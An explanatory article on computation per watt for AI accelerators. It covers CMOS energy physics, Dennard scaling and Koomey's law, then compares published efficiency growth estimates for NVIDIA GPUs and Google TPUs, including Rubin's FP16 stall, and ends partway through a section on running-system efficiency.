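# Growth in AI computation per watt and its physical limits

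## What computation per watt measures

Computation per watt is the amount of arithmetic a computer does each second for every watt it draws. For the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, it has risen from generation to generation, so a data center with a fixed electricity supply can do more computation when its operator replaces old chips with new ones. The measure matters because AI's electricity use is growing quickly. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the power used by AI computing at tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the peak demand of New York state, and reports that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year. Companies building data centers have already run short of grid connections. If the power supply stopped growing, computation could still grow for as long as efficiency did. How long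 that could continue depends on how fast efficiency improves and how much further physics and silicon technology allow it to improve.

### Operations, watts and joules

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that the computer holds in a binary form of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. A watt is also a rate, one joule of energy per second, so dividing one rate by the other cancels the seconds:

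(FLOP/s) ÷ W = (FLOP/s) ÷ (J/s) = FLOP/J

Computation per watt is the number of operations performed per joule. Engineers usually call it energy efficiency. Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent leading language model took around 10²⁶ operations. On chips that do 10¹² FLOP/J, those operations would take 10¹⁴ joules, or about 28 gigawatt-hours, excluding losses outside the chips.

The losses elsewhere are large, and a data center's useful output is a product of four terms:

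useful computation per second = facility power × share reaching the accelerators × peak FLOP/J × fraction of peak achieved

Facility power is all the electricity a data center draws, including for processors, memory, networking, power conversion and cooling. Accelerators are the chips that do the models' arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). According to Ostrovsky, less than half of an AI data center's power goes to the chips themselves. Cooling and power distribution use part of the rest. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware–Software Co-Design* (Makin and Maliakkal, 2025) gives a typical overhead of 0.1 to 0.6 watts for every watt used by computing equipment. Even at 0.6 watts, more than 60% of the electricity would reach the equipment, so if Ostrovsky's figure is right, a good deal must go to the network and the other parts of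 the servers.

The fraction of peak achieved is below one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for other chips to finish. Makin and Maliakkal give a secondhand figure of 30–50% for average GPU use in data centers. This figure measures how busy the chips are, and a busy chip can still run well below its peak.

Suppose a facility draws 100 megawatts, half of that power reaches accelerators with a peak efficiency of 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J, and the accelerators achieve 40% of that peak. The facility then performs 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 41 days. Raising both the share of power reaching the accelerators and the fraction of peak achieved to their maximum of 100% would multiply output by five at the same power. Further gains would have to come from higher peak FLOP/J. Physics sets a minimum energy for conventional computing,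 but as long as chips stay well above it, each doubling of peak FLOP/J can double the output from the same 100 megawatts.

The product of the four terms is correct only if their power figures match. Datasheets give peak FLOP/J at rated power, but chips in use often draw less. A chip running at 40% of its peak speed and 80% of its rated power achieves 50% of its peak FLOP/J, so a calculation based on the electricity actually drawn should use 50% rather than 40%.

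### One chip worked through

The H100, a GPU that NVIDIA announced in 2022, shows how much computation per watt depends on the figures used to calculate it. For the server version, NVIDIA lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second) and a thermal design power (TDP) of up to 700 watts. TDP is the heat that the chip's cooling must be able to remove. Datasheets use it as a stand-in for power draw, and it serves here as the rated power.

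Dividing 1,979 trillion by 700 would give the wrong answer, because the speed is a sparse figure. The chip can skip multiplications when zeros fall in a regular pattern among the model's numbers, and a sparse figure credits it with the skipped operations. A dense figure counts only operations that the chip performs. The University of Tübingen adds to its own table for the H100 that values without sparsity are half those shown. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, accordingly use 989.4 TFLOP/s, and the division becomes

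989.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s ÷ 700 W ≈ 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J

or about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The number 989 also appears on NVIDIA's own page, but against a different format, TF32, and with sparsity counted. It is an easy figure to misread.

The number format is the way the chip stores each number. FP16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses eight and FP4 four. Fewer bits mean less precision, but also smaller circuits and less data to move. One of the two FP8 layouts that NVIDIA (2022) describes for the H100 has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. Moving from FP16 to FP8 halves the storage and doubles the peak speed, which at a fixed rated power also doubles FLOP/J. The same 700-watt chip therefore has several efficiencies:

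| Number format | Listed peak (TFLOP/s) | Dense peak (TFLOP/s) | Dense FLOP/J at 700 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 34 | 34 | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| FP32 | 67 | 67 | 9.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| FP16, matrix units | 1,979 (sparse) | 989 | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| FP8, matrix units | 3,958 (sparse) | 1,979 | 2.8 × 10¹² |

Computation per watt is more than a hundred times higher for sparse FP8 than for dense FP64. Some of the difference comes from using fewer bits per number, and some comes from matrix units, which are circuits that only multiply and add grids of numbers.

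Comparisons between chip generations can also mislead when they mix number formats. NVIDIA advertised the H100 as having about six times the peak throughput of its predecessor, the A100. It attributed the gain to 22% more processor blocks, twice the work per block in each clock cycle, a clock about 1.3 times faster, and another factor of two from FP8, an 8-bit format the A100 lacked. The A100 does 312 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic at 400 watts, or 7.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J. The H100 is 1.8 times as efficient when both chips run dense FP16, and 3.6 times as efficient when its FP8 speed is compared with the A100's 16-bit speed.

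Peak speed is a calculated figure. The H100's 989.4 TFLOP/s is the product of 132 processor blocks, 4,096 operations per block per clock cycle, and a clock of 1.83 billion cycles per second. The chip is not guaranteed to hold that clock within 700 watts while every unit is working. The H100 NVL, a card with a limit of 350 to 400 watts, has a dense FP16 peak of about 835 TFLOP/s. At 400 watts, that is 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/J, about 50% more than the 700-watt version. Part of that advantage may be real, since slower chips can run at lower voltage, but part may be an artifact of dividing a calculated speed by a cooling limit.

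### How a transistor spends energy

Nearly all digital chips use CMOS, a silicon technology that pairs two types of transistor in each logic gate. One type connects the gate's output to the power supply, and the other connects it to ground. The output, the wire it drives and the inputs at the far end of the wire together act as a small capacitor, which stores electric charge.

To signal a one, the gate connects this capacitance C to the supply at voltage V. A charge of CV flows in, so the supply delivers CV² of energy. The capacitor stores half of this energy, and the other half becomes heat in the transistor. To signal a zero, the gate connects the capacitor to ground, and the stored half becomes heat too. A full cycle of charging and discharging therefore dissipates CV², and a single transition dissipates ½CV². Textbooks and papers use both expressions.

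Wires on a chip have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimeter, according to Ho and colleagues. Charging and discharging one millimeter of wire at 0.65 volts therefore takes about 0.08 picojoules, roughly an eighth of the energy the H100 uses per FP16 operation at its rated power and peak speed.

A CMOS gate holding its value draws almost no current except leakage, the small amount that flows through a transistor that is off. Earlier types of circuit drew power all the time. In an active machine, a gate is switching only about 1% of the time. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) credits the industry's move to CMOS in the 1980s with cutting the power needed for a given computation by a factor of more than 30.

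Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 30% halves the energy per switch, but it also slows the circuit. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) cites circuits that may use 100 times less energy by running slowly, near or below the voltage at which their transistors properly turn on. Designers can also give up efficiency for speed. In a National Research Council comparison that factors out differences in manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 is about six times faster than its i486 but consumes 23 times the power, so each instruction takes about four times the energy.

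### Dennard scaling and its end

For about three decades, shrinking transistors made them both faster and more energy-efficient. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) described how to do this in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. Their method divides every dimension and voltage by a factor κ and multiplies the concentration of the impurities that make the silicon conduct by κ. Because voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field inside keeps its strength, and the device behaves like a scale model of the original. The researchers tested this with κ = 5 by building transistors with insulating layers 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick. The two sets of electrical curves nearly coincided after voltage and current were rescaled by five.

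The industry took smaller steps, typically κ = 1.4, which multiplies each dimension by about 0.7. The consequences for one generation follow from CV², and the right-hand column shows what happens if the voltage stays where it was:

| Quantity | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Area per circuit | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Supply voltage | × 0.7 | × 1 |
| Energy per switch (CV²) | × 0.34 | × 0.7 |
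| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per circuit | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 |

When voltage fell with each generation, a chip of the same size could hold twice as many circuits, run them 1.4 times faster and give off no more heat, so computation per joule rose nearly threefold per generation. If voltage stays fixed, computation per joule rises only 1.4-fold, and a chip that runs all its new circuits at the higher clock speed gives off twice the heat.

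Voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns off by raising an energy barrier against the electrons, and the height of that barrier, in volts, is its threshold voltage. Heat gives the electrons a spread of energies, so a few always get over the barrier. According to the National Research Council, leakage increases about tenfold for every 100 millivolts the threshold is lowered. Thresholds started near 800 millivolts, where leakage was negligible. Multiplying the threshold by 0.7 in each of three generations lowers it to about 270 millivolts and raises the leakage per transistor more than 100,000-fold. The spread of energies depends only on temperature, so shrinking the transistor doesn't narrow it. Dennard and colleagues had seen this in 1974, when they wrote that the subthreshold behavior at room temperature "does not scale as desired".

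By the 90-nanometer generation of chips, in the early 2000s, leakage had become a noticeable part of chip power. Designers stopped lowering the threshold voltage, and they also had to keep the supply voltage up because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two. Leakage did not become the main use of power, though industry projections from that time had it overtaking switching within the decade. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that it made up less than 2% of a processor's energy use. Leakage instead limited energy savings by keeping the supply voltage up. *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications* (2016) observes that the voltage on the wires stopped falling along with that of the transistors, so a millimeter of wire kept using about as much energy as before.

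Estimates of when Dennard scaling ended range from 2000 to 2006, partly because they are based on different symptoms. The decline in voltage slowed first. Clock speeds leveled off around 2006, when processors reached the limits of power density, and *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) uses that year as the end date. Manufacturers turned to putting several slower cores on each chip, which use less energy per instruction but need software that can divide its work among them.

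### Koomey's law

In *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time*, Koomey (2010) divided the number of computations a machine does in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it uses in that hour. The power figures came from published surveys of early computers and from measurements of surviving machines. From 1946 to 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.6 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. An exponential curve fitted the data closely (R² of 0.983).

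That single trend line hid a slowdown. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey reanalyzed the same data and found a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000, attributing the change to the end of Dennard scaling. The law is now usually stated as Ho and colleagues give it, with a doubling every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years since.

Some studies report doubling times and others annual growth. If efficiency grows by a fraction g each year, the doubling time T in years is

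T = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g), and in reverse g = 2^(1/T) − 1

At 40% growth a year, close to the recent pace of AI chips, the doubling time T is 0.693 ÷ 0.336, or 2.06 years. The shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage is too crude at rates this high, giving 1.75 years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 1.5 years | 100-fold |
| 40% | 2.06 years | 29-fold |
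| 35% | 2.29 years | 21-fold |
| 29% | 2.7 years | 13-fold |

The 2.29-year row comes from *Evolution of computing energy efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) and applies to high-performance computers between 2008 and 2023. Over the same period, their performance doubled every 1.85 years, faster than their efficiency, presumably because they also drew more power.

Dennard's scaling rules give a doubling time close to the older figure of 1.5 years. If a generation lasts two years, a 2.7-fold gain per generation doubles efficiency about every 1.4 years, while a 1.4-fold gain at fixed voltage doubles it about every four years. The match with 1.5 years is partly luck, since the early decades of Koomey's record cover vacuum tubes and other technologies that CMOS replaced. The later doubling time of 2.7 years is more informative because it is shorter than the four years expected from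 shrinking at a fixed voltage. Small further cuts in voltage and changes in chip design must have supplied the rest of the gain.

Koomey's series also measures computation and power differently from the datasheets for AI chips. It counts computations using a benchmark score that makes a 1950s machine comparable with a laptop, and it uses measured rather than rated power. The series describes machines at full load. In Electronic Design in 2016, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD estimated that a typical computer works at its peak only 1–2% of the time, and argued that savings in idle and sleep modes mattered more for such devices. An accelerator in the middle of a training run has little idle time, so the slower trend at full load is the relevant one for AI.

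## Growth rates from chip datasheets

Published estimates of how quickly AI chips gain computation per watt range from 26% to 72% a year. Over ten years, the lower rate would multiply efficiency by ten and the higher one by about 230. All the estimates divide peak speed by rated power. Manufacturers publish both figures, so researchers can follow the trend across many chips back to the mid-2000s. The estimates differ because they cover different chips, years and kinds of arithmetic.

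### Published estimates

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of a single manufacturer. It collected specifications for 102 GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each quantity. One set of curves covers only the top GPU of each year, chosen by average peak speed across FP16, FP32 and FP64. In that set, FP16 speed grew 68.7% a year and rated power grew 8.6%. Dividing 1.687 by 1.086 gives 1.553, so FP16 computation per watt grew 55.3% a year and doubled every 1.57 years.

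Restricting the sample to top GPUs made little difference to this result. Across all 102 GPUs, FP16 speed and rated power both grew more slowly, at 62.3% and 4.6% a year. More than half of the models are rated between 200 and 300 watts, because a standard expansion card can draw only about 300. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data move between a chip and its memory, improved much less, growing 19.4% a year per watt among the top GPUs.

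Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public dataset of AI hardware, has published two lower figures. Its *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023, along with 1,948 other GPUs. FP32 computation per watt doubled every 3.0 years for the accelerators (uncertainty range 2.7 to 3.3 years), or 26% a year. For the other GPUs it doubled every 2.7 years, the same pace as the later version of Koomey's law. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs doubled about every two years. The group's current topic page, *AI energy use*, still gives roughly 40% a year.

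Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, used trends in GPU energy use to work out when regenerating an AI-made image will cost less than storing it. They found that the energy per FP16 operation on data-center GPUs falls by about 31% a year, and by about 42% at the lowest precision each GPU supports. Efficiency is the number of operations per unit of energy, so it rises by 45% a year at FP16 (1 ÷ 0.69 = 1.45) and 72% at the lowest precision (1 ÷ 0.58 = 1.72).

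Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, measured the efficiency of whole installations. From a dataset of about 500 systems, they selected the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. They divided each system's peak 16-bit speed by the peak power its data center needed, including cooling and power conversion. This ratio grew by a factor of 1.34 a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43). Where owners had not published a power figure, the researchers estimated it from the number and type of chips, so much of this series also depends on datasheets.

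*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares five generations of Google's TPU chips. It reports peak speed per rated watt, relative to the 2017 TPU v2, as 1.8 for TPU v3, 4.9 for v4, 5.2 for v5p and 29.3 for Ironwood, the 2025 generation. That is growth of 53% a year over eight years. However, the figures for the first four generations use BF16, Google's 16-bit format, while Ironwood's uses FP8, which runs twice as fast on that chip. With BF16 throughout, Ironwood's figure is about 14.7, and the growth rate falls to 40% a year.

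| Study | Sample | Arithmetic counted | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-center GPUs, 2016–2024 | Lowest precision on each chip | 72% | 1.3 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Top NVIDIA GPU of each year, 2007–2025 | FP16, with matrix units | 55% | 1.6 years |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-center GPUs, 2016–2024 | FP16, with matrix units | 45% | 1.9 years |
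| Jouppi and colleagues | Five TPU generations, 2017–2025 | BF16 throughout | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading GPUs and TPUs | Mainly 16-bit | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Pilz and colleagues | Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 16-bit, whole facility | 34% | 2.4 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 43 accelerators, 2010–2023 | FP32, without matrix units | 26% | 3.0 years |

The rows draw on overlapping data. Zheng and colleagues took their chips from Epoch AI's dataset, which now covers more than 180 accelerators and relies mostly on datasheets. Pilz and colleagues also used Epoch AI's chip data to estimate speed and power. The cluster of results between 34% and 45% therefore reflects shared inputs as well as a shared trend.

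### Growth from one generation to the next

Efficiency has improved unevenly, so a long-run average can be a poor guide to growth over shorter periods. Zheng and colleagues' FP16 series includes 14.14 joules per trillion operations for NVIDIA's P100 in 2016, 1.28 for the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 for the B200 in 2024. Efficiency rose elevenfold in the first four years, or 82% a year, and 2.9-fold in the next four, or 31% a year. The average over the whole period was 54% a year.

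The table adds the generations in between to show where the fast growth came from. It uses dense speeds. Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 generation, has two rows because operators can run it at different power limits.

| GPU | Year | Rated power | Dense FP16 peak (TFLOP/s) | FP16 efficiency (10¹² FLOP/J) | Efficiency in narrowest floating-point format (10¹² FLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 300 W | 21 | 0.07 | 0.07 (FP16) |
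| V100 | 2017 | 300 W | 125 | 0.42 | 0.42 (FP16) |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 W | 312 | 0.78 | 0.78 (FP16) |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 W | 989 | 1.41 | 2.8 (FP8) |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 W | 2,250 | 2.25 | 9.0 (FP4) |
| B300 | 2025 | 1,100 W | 2,250 | 2.05 | 12.7 (FP4) |
| Rubin | 2026 | 1,800 W | 4,000 | 2.22 | 19.4 (FP4) |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2,300 W | 4,000 | 1.74 | 15.2 (FP4) |

The B200's FP4 speed and the B300's FP16 speed are estimates based on the assumption that speed doubles, as it usually does, each time the number of bits halves. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300 departs from this pattern, with an FP4 speed about 3.1 times its FP8 speed.

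More than half of the elevenfold gain between the P100 and the A100, measured on a logarithmic scale, came in a single year, with the V100. The V100 has almost six times the peak speed of the P100 at the same rated power because it was the first NVIDIA GPU with matrix units, which the company calls Tensor Cores. An ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In one cycle, each of the V100's Tensor Cores multiplies two four-by-four grids of numbers and adds a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

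After that jump, growth was much slower. FP16 computation per watt rose 23% a year from the V100 to the A100, 35% a year to the H100 and 26% a year to the B200, averaging 27% a year from 2017 to 2024. It then fell 9% with the B300, because NVIDIA raised the chip's rated power but kept its FP16 speed the same. The B300's FP4 computation per watt was about 40% higher than the B200's.

Google's chips improved just as unevenly. From TPU v4 in 2021 to v5p in 2023, peak speed per rated watt rose only 6%. From v5p to Ironwood in 2025, it rose 2.8-fold in BF16, or 5.6-fold if Ironwood's FP8 speed is compared with v5p's. The v5p improved more in memory. Its bandwidth is 2.3 times that of v4 and, going by the rated power that Jouppi and colleagues give for whole systems, about 1.5 times as high per watt. Arithmetic and memory share a chip's power budget, so a measure that counts only arithmetic misses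 what the chip gains from the power used for memory.

Peak speed per chip has also grown much faster than peak speed per watt, because each chip now draws far more power. From the A100 to Rubin at 1,800 watts, FP16 speed rose 12.8-fold and rated power rose 4.5-fold, so speed per watt rose only 2.85-fold. With a fixed supply of electricity, total computation would rise only by that 2.85-fold gain.

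### Why the estimates disagree

The largest cause is how each study treats matrix units. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine ordinary cores and Tensor Cores in one series, using whichever is faster. They argue that the two compete for space on the same chip, so designers can trade one for the other. In their data, FP16 hardware in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017 together raised FP16 speed roughly tenfold. For older GPUs they use FP32 speeds, since those chips ran no faster with shorter numbers.

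Fitting an exponential curve spreads a jump like this over the whole period. If the jump comes halfway through an evenly spaced series lasting T years, it adds about 1.5 × ln(size of jump) ÷ T to the fitted logarithmic growth rate. For a tenfold jump in an 18-year series, the addition is

1.5 × 2.30 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.19

The fitted rate of 55.4% a year is a logarithmic rate of ln 1.554, or 0.44. Subtracting 0.19 leaves 0.25, or about 28% a year. This rough estimate is close to the 27% a year between the V100 and the B200, and to the 26% that Epoch AI's 2023 study found for FP32. That study put matrix units in a separate category and had FP16 figures for them from only eight chips, too few for a trend.

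The fastest and slowest single-format estimates are compatible because a given kind of circuit in a given format has gained a little under 30% a year, and the introduction of matrix units added one large step. The pooled rate of 55% correctly describes how much AI users gained between 2007 and 2025. It would be a sound forecast only if designers found another change as large as matrix units every couple of decades.

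Leaving out matrix units can also make a chip's ranking a poor guide to its value for AI. The most efficient chip in Epoch AI's FP32 comparison is the L40, a GPU that NVIDIA also sells for graphics, at about 3.0 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J. The H100 reaches less than a third of that in FP32 but is far better for training AI models, which spend most of their time on matrix multiplication in shorter formats. An FP32 trend is steady partly because it tracks arithmetic that AI developers have largely stopped using.

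The starting year has a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues begin with the P100, so their 45% includes the jump to matrix units. Pilz and colleagues begin in 2019, when the V100 already dominated AI supercomputers, and end with systems built on the H100. FP16 computation per watt rose 3.4-fold from the V100 to the H100, or 28% a year over the roughly five years between their adoption. Pilz and colleagues attribute most of their 34% to better chips and less than five percentage points a year to cooling and power distribution, which roughly accounts for the gap between 28% and 34%.

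Even within a generation, the choice of chip can change the result. In 2023 the best-performing GPU with a published price was the H100 NVL, the lower-power card with an apparent efficiency of 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/J. Using that card instead of the 700-watt version to represent its generation would reduce the B200's apparent efficiency gain over its predecessor from 59% to 7%. Differences of this size have little effect on a growth rate measured over 18 years, but they make one measured over two or three years close to meaningless. Del Sozzo and colleagues also object that Epoch AI's wide sample gives rarely used chips as much weight as common ones. One example is Meta's own accelerator, MTIA, which Epoch AI in 2024 ranked above the H100, at up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/J.

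Relying on rated power (TDP) is a smaller problem for measuring efficiency trends than for measuring the efficiency of single chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a textbook estimate that TDP is about two-thirds of the most a chip can draw, and they note that datasheet speeds assume a clock that a GPU can hold only briefly. If both errors stayed the same in percentage terms from one generation to the next, they would not affect the growth rate. That isn't guaranteed, and the growing number of power settings on recent chips makes it less likely.

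### Narrower formats and "Huang's law"

The remaining gap in the estimates, between 45% and 72% a year, comes from number formats. Zheng and colleagues' faster series moves to a shorter format whenever a new chip supports one. From 2016 to 2024, the shortest format went from 16 bits to four. Each halving doubles the speed, so the two halvings multiply efficiency by four, which is 19% a year over eight years. Multiplying 1.45 by 1.19 gives 1.72, which matches the faster series' growth of 72% a year.

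The best-known claim of this kind is "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The version that the company presented in 2024 has AI computing speed rising a thousandfold in eight years. It starts with the P100 at 19 TFLOP/s in FP16 and ends with a Blackwell GPU at 20,000 TFLOP/s in FP4. That is growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years. The comparison concerns speed rather than efficiency, and it breaks down into parts:

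| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Counting skipped operations (sparsity) | 2 |
| Going from 16 bits to four | 4 |
| Higher rated power | about 4 |
| More dense FP16 operations per joule | about 33 |
| Total | about 1,050 |

The factor of 33 includes the one-time gain from matrix units. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize Huang's law for relying on only five chips or generations and for treating operations of different precision as interchangeable. They calculate that the law's growth rate is 65 percentage points above the fastest trend in their own data, FP16 speed with sparsity counted.

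They add that mixing formats is "certainly incorrect" for predicting future progress, since formats cannot keep getting shorter. A four-bit format can be halved only twice, to two bits and then to one. If each halving doubled efficiency, the two together would add a final factor of four. Shorter formats do save energy, but their usefulness depends on whether models still train and run well with so little precision.

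### Rubin and the stall in FP16

Rubin is the clearest case of a chip whose progress depends on the number format. NVIDIA's specification page lists its speed in each format but no rated power for the GPU alone, so the best evidence for its power comes from other sources. The performance charts in NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet are based on an assumed 1,800 watts per GPU, according to their notes. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, put the rating at 2,300 watts, up from 1,800.

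According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, the two figures are default settings of the same chip, which operators select in software. NVIDIA considers 1,800 watts the most efficient setting, while 2,300 watts gives the highest speed. The higher setting raises a whole rack's power draw by 20% but raises speed by much less.

| Format | Rubin peak (TFLOP/s) | FLOP/J at 1,800 W | FLOP/J at 2,300 W |
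|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 33 | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| FP32 | 130 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 5.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| TF32, matrix units | 2,000 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 8.7 × 10¹¹ |
| FP16, matrix units | 4,000 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 1.7 × 10¹² |
| FP8, matrix units | 17,500 | 9.7 × 10¹² | 7.6 × 10¹² |
| FP4, matrix units | 35,000 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| FP4, matrix units, sparse | 50,000 | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 2.2 × 10¹³ |

On datasheet figures, FP16 computation per watt has not improved since 2024. Rubin's FP16 efficiency is 1% below that of the B200, which came out two years earlier, at Rubin's 1,800-watt setting and 23% below at its 2,300-watt setting. The true difference is probably between these figures, because NVIDIA does not specify which setting its listed speeds apply to, and a chip limited to 1,800 watts may not reach them.

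In FP4, by contrast, Rubin's computation per watt is 2.2 times the B200's at the lower setting and 1.7 times at the higher one, or growth of 47% and 30% a year respectively. The gains in FP8 are the same. Over the longer period from the H100 in 2022 to Rubin, FP8 computation per watt rose between 28% and 36% a year, close to the underlying rate for FP16 before its growth stalled.

Chu and colleagues attribute the split to the chip's design. Compared with the Blackwell GPU in NVIDIA's previous rack system, Rubin has 224 processor blocks instead of 160 and a clock of 2.38 billion cycles per second instead of 1.90 billion. Together, these changes multiply speed by 1.75. NVIDIA also doubled the width of the matrix units, but only for FP8 and FP4, which raises the gain in those formats to 3.5. The listed gain in FP16 is 1.6, slightly below the 1.75 expected from the block count and clock. Even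 with the full 1.75 gain, which would bring FP16 speed to 4,400 TFLOP/s, efficiency at 1,800 watts would be only 8% above the B200's.

Efficiency has fallen in the formats that scientific computing relies on. Rubin does more than 60% fewer FP64 operations per joule than the H100, and about 25% fewer FP32 operations. NVIDIA offers software that emulates these formats on the matrix units, with a listed peak of 200 TFLOP/s in FP64, but even at that speed the gain over the H100's ordinary FP64 cores is small for four years of development.

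The stall in FP16 efficiency extends beyond NVIDIA. Based on Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison of manufacturers, AMD's 2025 MI355X has 1.12 times the FP16 speed of NVIDIA's B300 at 1.27 times the rated power, or about 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP/J. With Meta's MTIA included, chips from three companies, released over about three years, have efficiencies near 2 × 10¹² FLOP/J.

This is weak evidence that silicon itself has stopped improving, because NVIDIA chose to devote most of Rubin's new circuitry to shorter formats, expecting its customers to move to them. The comparison also uses rated power, which is a single limit for all formats. If FP4 work sets that limit, a Rubin running only FP16 may draw less than 1,800 watts and do more computation per joule than the table suggests, though confirming this would require a measurement.

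The sparse FP4 figure deserves more caution than the dense ones. Chu and colleagues report that programmers mostly ignored the fixed-pattern sparsity of earlier GPUs because it reduced accuracy. Rubin instead finds zeros in the data as it computes, so the speedup depends on how many there are. Chu and colleagues think developers are more likely to use Rubin's version, but report that many engineers doubt it will work well and that the 50,000 TFLOP/s figure may turn out to be "purely marketing".

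Memory bandwidth per watt rose more slowly than FP4 computation per watt. NVIDIA advertised 22 terabytes per second for Rubin between February and June 2026, but its current page gives 19.2. At the current figure and 1,800 watts, Rubin offers a third more bandwidth per watt than the B200, a gain of about 15% a year. At 2,300 watts, the gain is only 4% in total. Google's TPUs gained bandwidth per rated watt at about 15% a year from 2017 to 2025. When arithmetic speed improves faster than memory bandwidth, chips spend more of their time waiting for data, and a rising share of their peak computation goes unused unless programmers find ways to reuse data on the chip.

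ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers a talk in August, reports that NVIDIA has begun to advertise Rubin's performance by site instead of by chip. The specification page lists 160 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s of dense FP16 for a 100-megawatt data center with 40,000 GPUs, or 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/J for the whole facility. Figures from Pilz and colleagues imply about 6.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J for xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025. Site-level efficiency has therefore risen 2.4-fold, although the chips' FP16 efficiency rose at most 1.6-fold over the H100's.

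The difference is partly due to how much power each design sets aside per GPU. Colossus needs about 1,500 watts of supply for each 700-watt GPU. NVIDIA's site has 2,500 watts per GPU in total, which would leave only 200 watts for other processors, networking and cooling at the 2,300-watt setting. NVIDIA must therefore be assuming that GPUs usually draw less than their maximum, yet the listed speed is just the peak speed of one GPU multiplied by 40,000. NVIDIA also expects to fit up to 40% more GPUs per watt of supply by smoothing out short peaks in demand and managing power across the system. That would help an operator with a fixed grid connection, but it would not reduce the energy used per operation.

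## Measurements of running systems

Because chips rarely reach their datasheet peak, benchmark designers measure how much useful output a running system produces for the power it uses. For language models, the unit of output is usually the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. Recent gains are much larger by this measure than by datasheet figures. NVIDIA's GB300, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, produces 15 to 80 times as much output per megawatt as servers built on the H200, which is an H100 with more memory. On their datasheets, the GB300's chips do at most about 4.5 times as many operations per joule as the H200.

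### Why chips run below their peak

In training, the losses are moderate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's H100s achieved 38–43% of peak 16-bit speed on runs using up to 16,384 GPUs. Training handles thousands of tokens at once, so a chip uses each model weight it fetches from memory in many calculations. Communication between chips need not slow training much either. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that going from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs cut the time for one training benchmark from 16 minutes to about four, a nearly proportional speedup.

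Generating text uses far less of the peak, because a model writes one token at a time and must fetch its weights again for each one. At its listed bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, Rubin can read about 3.84 × 10¹³ four-bit weights a second. At its dense FP4 peak, it can do 17.5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications in that second and as many additions. A token needs one multiplication and one addition per weight. To keep the matrix units busy, each weight fetched would have to serve

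17.5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 3.84 × 10¹³ ≈ 456 tokens

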